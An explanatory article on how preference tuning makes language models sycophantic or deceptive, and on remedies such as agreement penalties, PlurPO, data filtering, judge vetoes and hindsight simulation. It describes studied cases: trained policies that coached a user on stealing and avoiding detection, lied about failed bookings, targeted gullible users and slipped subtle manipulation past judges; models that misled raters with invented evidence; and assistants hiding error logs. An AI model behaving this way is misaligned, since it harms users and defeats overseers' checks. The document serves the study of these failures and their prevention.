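Suppose a teacher model agrees with mistaken users half the time. Its developers tune it on ratings with the HH-RLHF gap of 0.35 at beta = 0.1, which raises its agreement to 97%. Another developer then fine-tunes a new model on the teacher's answers, and it also learns to agree 97% of the time. Tuning the new model on the same ratings raises its agreement only to 99.9%. In stage-by-stage tests, fine-tuning would appear to produce 97% of the final score, although the entire increase over the teacher's original 50% came from ratings.

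This would explain high scores that barely rise during preference tuning, but not why some scores fell. Preference pairs that rewarded the tested kind of agreement should have kept increasing it, so where scores fell, the preference data probably didn't reward it.

As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues measured the same direction in Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of replies people wrote on Reddit. The replies scored lower than both the fine-tuning and the preference data in all three families. This is consistent with preference-tuned models having added agreement to the fine-tuning data, but Reddit users may just be blunter than people hired to write helpful answers.

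A more direct test would fine-tune three copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts. The first copy would train on answers written by people, the second on answers from a teacher model before its preference tuning, and the third on answers from the same teacher afterwards. If only the third copy became much more sycophantic, the ratings used to tune the teacher would be the likely cause. The study also can't show how far human raters are to blame, because preference tuning doesn't have to involve people, and an LLM judge can reward agreement too if its rubric is badly written.

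Information a model receives about the user after training can also make it agree more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers who test only without such profiles may therefore underestimate how much sycophancy users will see.

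### When optimisation increases agreement

The analysis by Shapira and colleagues helps explain why ratings can increase sycophancy in one model and reduce it in another. Their condition for a feature to spread implies that agreement spreads when the average of exp(r/beta) is higher over the starting model's agreeing answers than over its correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's bias toward agreement to the ratings. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can reveal this bias. The measure is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is enough data, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average for correction exactly when this number is positive. A share of wins, like the 59% above, is only a rough substitute, because a few pairs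 in which raters strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement.

One study tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. Best-of-N sampling increased agreement on the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second.

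Training can also increase agreement when agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections, if a few very persuasive ones score high. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.2, and the remaining tenth defend the user's mistake so persuasively that they score 1. The average agreeing answer scores −0.08, so the reward seems to favour correction. But at beta = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2,200, almost entirely because of the persuasive tenth. Real reward models may well score some answers this way, because Sharma and colleagues found their most convincing agreeing answers by searching for high scores. A developer should therefore check the highest-scoring agreeing answers as well as the average.

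### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement on prompts where the user is wrong, a developer can subtract a penalty from every agreeing answer to those prompts. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

penalty = beta × ln(average of exp(r/beta) over agreeing answers / average of exp(r/beta) over correcting answers)

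If this is negative, the penalty is zero. When every agreeing answer scores 0.35 more than every correction, the penalty is 0.35. In the example with the persuasive tenth, it is 0.1 × ln(2,200), or about 0.77. Shapira and colleagues prove that training with this penalty gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. The model therefore keeps as much as possible of what it would have learned from the ratings.

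The guarantee covers only how often the policy agrees. Because the penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, it doesn't change which of them training makes more likely. In the example, the policy would agree with mistaken users as often as before training, but nearly all of its agreeing answers would be the persuasive kind, up from a tenth.

The penalty also does not reduce the sycophancy that a model already has. The fine-tuned models that Yang and colleagues tested often sided with users before preference tuning, and with this penalty they would continue to do so at the same rate. A developer who wanted less agreement would need a larger penalty and would have to decide how much less.

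The method also requires detecting when the user is wrong and whether an answer agrees with them. Both are difficult when the user implies a belief without stating it, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector can learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. They did not test the correction in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

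### Giving other people in the story a veto

A penalty on agreement with false claims doesn't help much when there is no fact to check, such as when someone asks whether they were right to skip their sister's wedding. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that models flatter users in such cases partly because they are trained with only the user in mind, not the other people involved. Their method, Pluralistic Preference Optimization (PlurPO), creates preference pairs without human raters.

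When a prompt describes a conflict, a frozen copy of the model lists people the advice might affect and picks the three most relevant. In the wedding case, these might be the sister, her new husband and a parent. The model being trained then writes ten answers. Some respond to the user in the ordinary way, some take the viewpoint of one of the three people, and others respond to the story retold from someone else's perspective. Without this variety, a model that usually sides with the user might produce no critical answers to learn from.

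The frozen copy then classifies each answer as endorsing the user's action or pushing back, and simulates whether each person, including the user, would accept that stance. In each training pair, the preferred answer is one that everyone accepts and the other is one that somebody vetoes. The model trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO and repeats the process three times in the main experiment.

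| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from people's rate of endorsing the user, on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Clears a user whom Reddit readers judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clears both sides when each tells the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

The last test is the most convincing because it needs no outside verdict. Two people in a dispute usually can't both be blameless, so a model that clears whoever is speaking is responding to the speaker. The trained model made the opposite error, blaming both, about as often as it cleared both. On the ordinary Reddit posts, it wrongly blamed more users than the untrained model did, but its verdicts were better overall than those of any alternative tested.

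The endorsement rates in the first two rows leave out answers that took no explicit side, which were the majority before training. Qwen3-8B, the main model tested, took an explicit side in 15.7% of its answers to people planning harm before training and in 85.5% after. A large part of the improvement therefore came from the model criticising users it had previously answered without taking sides.

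Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to stay neutral, but it accepted users' framing and validated their feelings much more often than the PlurPO model. When a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, the neutral model told him that his feelings were valid and didn't discuss what he had done.

PlurPO depends partly on human judgement, because the researchers adjusted its prompts and settings until the model endorsed users about as often as people did on a separate set of advice questions. They trained a separate model for each of the four tests, so the results don't show how one assistant would handle all of them. GPT-5 mini judged the answers, and no users rated the trained models. If people prefer flattering answers, as the *Science* research suggests, a developer who continued training a PlurPO model on users' ratings might undo the correction.

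The method also depends on someone other than the user having a reason to object. The sister can veto an answer that excuses the user for missing her wedding, but when a user asks about a changing mole, false reassurance mainly harms the user. The simulated user could veto it, but only if the model simulating them detected the danger the real user had missed.

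## Filtering and relabelling the training examples

A developer who already has a set of ratings can edit it before training. She can drop unreliable raters, pairs on which raters disagreed, or pairs in which an LLM judge finds harm. She can also swap the winner and the loser where she thinks raters chose badly, or give some groups of examples more weight. For each edit, she has to assume something about where the error is.

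| Edit | Where it assumes the error is | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop contested pairs | In slips and unclear pairs, with one right choice underneath | Raters want different things |
| Drop pairs a judge finds harmful | In answers that the judge can recognise as harmful | The judge misses the subtle cases |
| Relabel pairs | In a known kind of choice, for which the developer knows the right answer | The developer is wrong about some of the pairs |
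| Reweight groups | In the mix of raters or prompts, while the choices themselves are sound | Every group makes the same mistake |

### Contested pairs

Dropping pairs that raters disagree on works well when one answer is right and raters make occasional mistakes. Suppose three raters judge which of two answers gives the correct date of a battle, and each independently has a 90% chance of choosing correctly. They all agree on 73% of such pairs, and when they do, their choice is right 99.9% of the time.

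Now suppose the two answers advise a woman on whether her ageing father should move into a care home. Seven in ten people prefer the answer that puts his safety first, and the rest prefer the one that keeps him with his family. None of them has made a mistake, but three raters picked at random will all agree on only 37% of such pairs. The last column below gives the share of safety-first answers after training at beta = 0.5, for a policy that initially gave each answer half the time.

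| Labels used for training | Share favouring safety first | Fitted reward gap | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's choice | 70% | 0.85 | 84% |
| Majority vote of three raters | 78% | 1.29 | 93% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 93% | 2.54 | 99% |

Keeping only unanimous pairs cuts the minority's share of the labels from 30% to 7%, even though the minority's preferences haven't changed. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that methods that treat disagreement as noise assume every item has a single objective label. That assumption holds for a factual item such as a date, but it may not hold for advice about a care home.

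Filtering can also remove a lot of data. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so keeping only the pairs on which they agreed would remove about half the dataset.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of handling disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, with about three raters per answer. Raters' scores differed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on different versions of the toxicity ratings. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for unanimous ratings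 only.

Those results favour keeping disagreement, but the versions also differed greatly in size, from 5,475 individual ratings to at most 1,761 majority votes and probably only about 260 unanimously rated answers. More data alone might explain much of the difference in results. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented minority views any better.

The ratings suggest that a filter could remove views that differ by gender and race. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. If such differences cause people to disagree about an answer, dropping contested answers removes the cases where the rater's group matters most.

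The choice of labellers can remove some disagreement before anyone rates a pair, so high agreement in a dataset may partly reflect who was hired. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), OpenAI selected its labellers partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, while Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

### Weighting groups

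Reweighting keeps every choice but changes how much each one counts. When fitting the reward model, the developer multiplies each pair's −log P by a weight.

Suppose half of an assistant's users are over 50, but this group supplied only 200 of its 1,000 ratings. Giving each of their ratings a weight of 2.5 (0.5/0.2) and every other rating a weight of 0.625 (0.5/0.8) makes the two groups count equally. If 70% of the older raters and 40% of the younger ones prefer plain answers to friendly ones, the weighting raises the plain answers' share from 46% to 55%, and the reward model scores plain answers higher than friendly ones instead of lower.

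Weighting makes the result somewhat less precise. Dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights gives 640, so the 1,000 weighted ratings are about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. If only 20 older people had taken part, each would have a weight of 25, and a few unusual raters could decide the result.

The developer also has to know who gave each rating. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends collecting this information, partly because it allows this kind of correction, and releasing each rater's labels separately. Some datasets lack both. HelpSteer2, for example, provides combined scores with no rater identities, according to *Whose Gold?*.

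Weights can't correct a mistake that every group makes, such as preferring the reassuring answer about a changing mole.

### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

When a dataset has only one choice per pair, the developer can't tell which pairs raters would disagree on. She can instead look for choices that a reward model fails to reproduce even after training on them.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (*SEAL*, 2025) compared an open reward model before and after training on the 160,800 pairs of answers in HH-RLHF. After training, the model still scored the rejected answer higher on 26% of the pairs. On 8% of all pairs, it had scored the rater's preferred answer higher before training but scored the rejected one higher afterward.

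They also had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each answer was helpful and whether it was harmless. Its marks favoured neither answer on 73% of the pairs. When the researchers read pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell which answer was better. But the marks were only yes or no, so two helpful answers of unequal quality counted as a tie.

These ambiguous pairs are a reasonable target for filtering. If neither answer is better, a rater may choose based on something trivial, such as a cheerful tone, and the reward model then learns to score the tone. But dropping all 73% would leave only about 43,000 pairs, and Revel and colleagues do not report training a reward model on the rest. A developer could instead keep the ambiguous pairs and record them as ties.

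Raters may have chosen the worse answer in some of the pairs that the reward model got wrong. When GPT-4 Turbo preferred one answer, it agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. The reward model was also more likely to disagree with the rater when the rejected answer had good qualities, such as harmlessness, or the chosen one had bad qualities, such as sexually explicit content.

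A mismatch is weak evidence of a wrong label. The 26% of labels that a reward model misses may only reflect ordinary disagreement between raters, since InstructGPT's trained raters disagreed with one another about as often. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may also share a bias from similar training text, and Revel and colleagues found that some of the marks changed when another language model did the labelling. Sending these pairs to new raters would be safer than flipping their labels automatically.

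### Training on users who reward harm

An LLM judge can also look for harm directly and veto examples before training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users who sometimes reward harmful answers. They used four kinds of task:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes an urge, such as drinking or stealing, and rates the assistant highly for supporting it.
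- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a ticket, hotel room or table. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error.
- In action-advice, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling. Those who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- In political-questions, the user's wording reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users in most tasks and rated each answer from 1 to 10, while GPT-4o mini did both in the action-advice task. The policy also started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

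In each round, the policy held new conversations with these users. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the policy on those examples with KTO and repeated the process with the updated policy until the ratings stopped rising.

Before training, the policy behaved well except in some action-advice conversations. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four tasks, and this behaviour grew more extreme as training continued. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained policy called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid detection. In booking-assistance, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

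Real users would probably not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy-talk users susceptible, giving them profiles that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the policy learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The policy could target gullible users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In another experiment, half the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the others' only in favourite colour. The policy learned to encourage harm in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue. When the two groups opened with identical messages, the policy had to distinguish them during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with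 the others.

### Adding safety data or a veto

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in examples from two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the policy's results on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was under control.

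The veto used GPT-4o mini as the judge and was tried in four designs. In the simplest, the judge was asked whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful, and the conversation was discarded if it answered yes. In the second, the judge was given a list of principles. In the third, it scored harm from 1 to 5, and conversations scoring above 2 were discarded. The fourth used the same question as the first, but added the vetoed answers to the negative examples instead of discarding them.

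The vetoes often reduced harm, but no design worked best everywhere, and the results differed between tasks.

| Task | Learned from ratings alone | With a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Encourages harmful urges | The judge removed much of the harm from the training data, but the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases left |
| Political-questions | Agrees with extreme opinions | Much the same as in therapy-talk |
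| Booking-assistance | Claims that failed bookings succeeded | The policy did not learn to lie about bookings, but steered users away from booking |
| Action-advice | Leaves out risks so that more users go ahead | The judge missed much of the subtle nudging, which stayed common in the training data |

In booking-assistance, when the tool fails to book a ticket, the policy might ask the user whether they really want to visit New York in such weather. This avoids mentioning the failure without stating anything false. If the user then decides to stay at home, they may never learn that the tool failed, whereas a user who was told that they had a ticket would eventually find out that they didn't.

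Williams and colleagues showed this judge the tool's error and told it in its instructions that the user couldn't see the error and that hiding an error was an example of deception. The judge still let many of the diversions through.

### What a filter leaves behind

A filter can remove most of the manipulative examples from a dataset but leave a higher proportion of subtle ones among those that remain. Suppose the highly rated examples include 100 manipulative ones, 80 blatant and 20 subtle, and a judge catches 95% of the blatant examples and 40% of the subtle ones. Filtering then leaves 4 blatant and 12 subtle examples, so the subtle share rises from 20% to 75%.

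| | Before the filter | Caught | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Subtle | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| Subtle share | 20% | | 75% |

The policy is now trained on far fewer manipulative examples, which is an improvement. But three-quarters of those that remain are subtle, so if the policy learns to manipulate at all, it will mostly learn to do so subtly.

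Repeated training can make this worse. If the next policy's manipulative answers have the same mix as the examples the judge missed, 100 of them will contain 25 blatant and 75 subtle ones. The same judge catches about 54 of these, down from 84, and nearly all of the other 46 are subtle. Its catch rate on each kind hasn't changed, but the policy now produces more subtle answers, which the judge usually misses.

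To detect this, a developer can have careful raters search a sample of the examples that passed the filter. Counting vetoes would be misleading, because a fall from 84 to 54 could look as though the policy had become less manipulative.

This example doesn't explain therapy-talk, where the judge recognised most of the harm and the policy could still learn the harmful behaviour. The negative examples may be part of the reason. When a susceptible user gives honest advice a thumbs-down, that advice becomes a negative example. A judge that screens for harmful answers isn't designed to remove it, so training still pushes the policy away from honest advice. Adding vetoed answers to the negative examples doesn't correct this, because the honest advice is still among them. The developer would have to find the honest advice and mark it as good.

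### How far the result carries

The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a policy to target susceptible users, but not how often that would happen in a real product. The users were language models instructed how to react, and some conditions were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in action-advice turned out well for the user. Williams and colleagues argue that targeting could emerge even if only a small minority of real users rated harmful behaviour highly.

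The main policy was also small by current standards. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small. They saw no significant further increase in harm when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps instead of one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training.

KTO trained the policy directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model. Williams and colleagues expect other methods to give similar results because the cause is the imperfect feedback. An early version that only imitated the best-rated answers did give similar results. But they didn't test whether a reward model trained on everyone's ratings would learn what 2% of users reward. If it never saw users' profiles or earlier messages, it would have little information to distinguish those users from the rest. Paid raters offer some protection for the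 same reason, since the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the veto results. The closest later work is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages, and the models were trained on the message the majority preferred.

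El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in the output of two models, each trained in two ways. Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, though often from a low base. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% with the simpler training method. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts but fell in Llama's.

They also asked human participants to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. Participants favoured the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This supports using simulated customers to predict what people find persuasive, but the comparison did not test whether a filter would have prevented the misrepresentation.

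### Finding what a dataset rewards

A veto requires someone to describe the harm beforehand. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method that first searches preference data for the features that predict raters' choices.

First, the method converts both answers in a pair into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.

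Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model uses the description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if those labels correlate significantly with its values.

Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with the difference in length held constant. Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over random guessing in predicting which answer was chosen.

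Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down the reasons for their choices, which the method never saw. A language model matched 60% of those reasons to one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), derives general principles from preference data by prompting a language model. When each method proposed ten features for each of five datasets, 43 of the new method's 50 features were significant predictors, compared with 28 of the earlier method's.

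The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read pairs in which the refusal feature was especially strong and found that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answers often contained unsafe content. The earlier method had missed the preference against refusals. But in HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, so a developer who combined the two datasets would be training on conflicting preferences.

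Finding a feature that predicts raters' choices doesn't show where the error is. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Most of the annotators were centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggested that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to what the user had asked. Their choices were reasonable, so flipping the labels would introduce errors. It would be better to add prompts for which sustainability is relevant, so that the reward model doesn't learn to penalise it everywhere.

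The same analysis can identify minority tastes that a developer may want to keep. Community Alignment's annotators generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting this preference separately for each annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions of their other choices. A developer could use this method to give people the format they like without also tailoring answers to their politics.

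### Flipping the labels

Movva and colleagues judged that raters in Chatbot Arena were wrong to vote against refusals. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, relabelled the refusal as the winner, and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the edited data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on mathematics, instruction following and other abilities did not change significantly.

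Flipping a label has a stronger effect than dropping the pair. Suppose raters compare an unsafe answer with a refusal for each of 100 dangerous requests, and prefer the unsafe answer in 80 of them. The developer finds 50 of those 80 choices. If she drops them, the unsafe answer is still preferred in 30 of the remaining 50 pairs, or 60%. If she flips them, it is preferred in only 30 of 100, and the reward model learns to favour refusing.

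Wrongly flipping a pair also does more damage than wrongly dropping it. If ten of the 50 requests were harmless, such as questions about how to sharpen a kitchen knife, dropping them would lose ten good examples, while flipping them would train the reward model to score refusals of such requests higher than helpful answers. A developer should therefore read a sample of the pairs before flipping them, and test the new reward model on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

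The improvement to 46.2% is large, but the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues tested only the reward model, so their results don't show how much safer a policy trained with it would be, or whether that policy would refuse too often.

Their method is also poorly suited to factual errors, because the embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. It might reveal that raters prefer reassurance about a mole to advice to see a doctor, but someone would still need to know which moles were dangerous to decide which of those choices to flip.

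## Showing raters the errors and consequences they cannot see

Developers can correct raters' choices afterwards by filtering and relabelling them. They can also help raters choose better by showing them errors they would otherwise miss, or what happens to someone who follows the model's advice.

In an early example of the problem, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots in 2017 by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

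Raters had little time to notice such errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that the clips lasted one to two seconds and that raters typically answered in three to five. Raters could mark a pair as too hard to compare, but someone who believes the hand is holding the object has no reason to do so. The training method also assumed a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random, which doesn't help when raters all make the same mistake.

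The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do this because they knew what the raters were getting wrong.

### Wrong answers that look right

A wrong answer that reads well is the text equivalent of the misplaced hand. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such answers more convincing.

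In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Raters saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct and could write and run their own tests. The 35 raters in the first task were experienced native English speakers, the ten in the second were university students who could program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

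The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the reward | Approval of wrong outputs | Raters' overall error rate | Rise in approval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

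The first column of results covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

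The programming result is partly built into the reward. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Training on this reward produces programs that pass simple tests, but the policy's wrong programs could also pass the raters' own tests, which it had never seen.

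The time limit also meant that readers had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming, because most people need around a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage. The results therefore apply to raters who can't check everything. Wen and colleagues did not test how the results would change if raters had more time or expertise.

In the same study, models trained on actual correctness became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often. So reinforcement learning can make errors more convincing when it rewards answers that raters fail to check, but this isn't inevitable.

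A developer may not discover this by reading a few answers, because the same arguments may mislead the developer too. A detector that reads a model's internal activations didn't help much either. It almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's programs. A more dependable check is to have several people judge a small sample without a time limit, then compare their verdicts with the quick ratings, both before and after training. If quick raters approve more of the wrong answers after training, their rising approval is not evidence of a better model.

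### Giving raters a critic

Another model can search an answer for errors and point them out to the rater. Wen and colleagues mention such critiques as one way to help raters, along with machine-written tests and debates between models. They note that Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors in 2022, but that most studies of assistance had not included such errors. Critiques that catch only obvious errors would help little with the answers in Wen's experiment, which had become convincing enough to survive a rater's usual checks.

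Critics can also object to correct answers, and a rater may believe them. Whether a critic helps overall depends partly on how many answers are wrong. Suppose a rater working alone approves half of all wrong programs. With a critic, she catches half of the errors she would have missed, but mistaken objections also lead her to reject one correct program in ten.

| In 100 programs | Extra errors caught | Correct programs rejected |
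|---|---|---|
| 60 wrong, 40 correct | 15 | 4 |
| 4 wrong, 96 correct | 1 | about 10 |

The critic is useful on the difficult batch but probably not on the easy one, unless a missed error would be very harmful. A developer therefore needs to measure both effects on the kinds of answers the raters will see. The critic could also learn to make persuasive objections instead of correct ones if its developers rewarded critiques that raters found convincing.

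### Events outside the rater's view

Some errors don't appear in the answer. An assistant may search the web, run commands or book a ticket, while the rater sees only its report or part of a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from feedback based on such partial views.

One example is an assistant that installs software and can either let error messages appear in the log or add an instruction that suppresses them. If the installation fails with the messages suppressed, the log has no record of it, and the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

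Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to the user, a failure she knows about is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −10 because she discovers it at a bad moment. Half of all attempts succeed. When the rater sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing, which she values at 0. She therefore values an empty log at −1.

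| Assistant's habit | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hides errors | 0 | 4.5 |

The rater's choices will train the reward model to favour hiding errors, although this is worse for the user. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned something similar from simulated users who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

In this example, showing errors scores higher only if the rater thinks that more than half of empty logs hide a failure. But telling raters to be more suspicious can create a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A suspicious rater assumes the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to print a long log to prove it did the work, even though the rater would rather not read it.

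Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover the general case. Suppose training finds a policy that looks best to raters but isn't actually best, and the truly best policies look worse to them. Compared with a truly best policy, it must then show at least one of the following:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate its results by more on average, and it looks better to them overall.
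- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate its results by less on average, but the results themselves are worse.

The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to what she believes happened. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more wouldn't help. DPO has the same problem because it also fits the rater's choices.

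A developer could try to correct for the rater's limited view by modelling what she believes when she sees each log. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. The method found the best policy in three cases, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so a developer can't learn from the rater's choices that she would object to the suppression.

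Real raters' beliefs are also harder to specify, and they differ from person to person. When raters' choices contain enough information to infer their values, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But nobody forms a belief about every command an assistant might have run, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter to them.

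Showing raters more is often simpler. A developer could attach the tool's error messages to each answer, or pay for a full inspection of some tasks and combine those ratings with cheaper ones based on partial views. Raters could also question the assistant about what it did, although this helps only if it answers truthfully. Lang and colleagues leave out the harder case in which the assistant itself reports the results. For example, an assistant that manages someone's savings could falsely tell them that the balance is growing.

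### Rating the advice after its outcome

The most important information for judging advice may not exist yet when the advice is given. A shopper can read a whole recommendation and still not know whether the television will do what she needs. If she rates the adviser immediately, she has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction by making the television sound better than it is.

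Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the outcome first. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and the method has four steps:

1. The user talks to the adviser. A shopper might say that she needs a television with 8K resolution.
2. She makes a decision, which may be to buy nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome of her decision. For example, she learns that the television she bought has only 4K resolution.
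4. She rates the adviser, or chooses between two advisers, with this outcome in mind.

Developers can then train on these judgements with ordinary RLHF or DPO. The method changes only when the rater judges and what she knows.

The simulated outcome must not depend on what the adviser claimed. If the world model's prompt includes the whole conversation, and the adviser falsely claimed that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, the model might simulate a buyer enjoying an 8K picture, and training would reward the lie. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. The adviser's words can still affect what the shopper buys, but not how well the purchase works.

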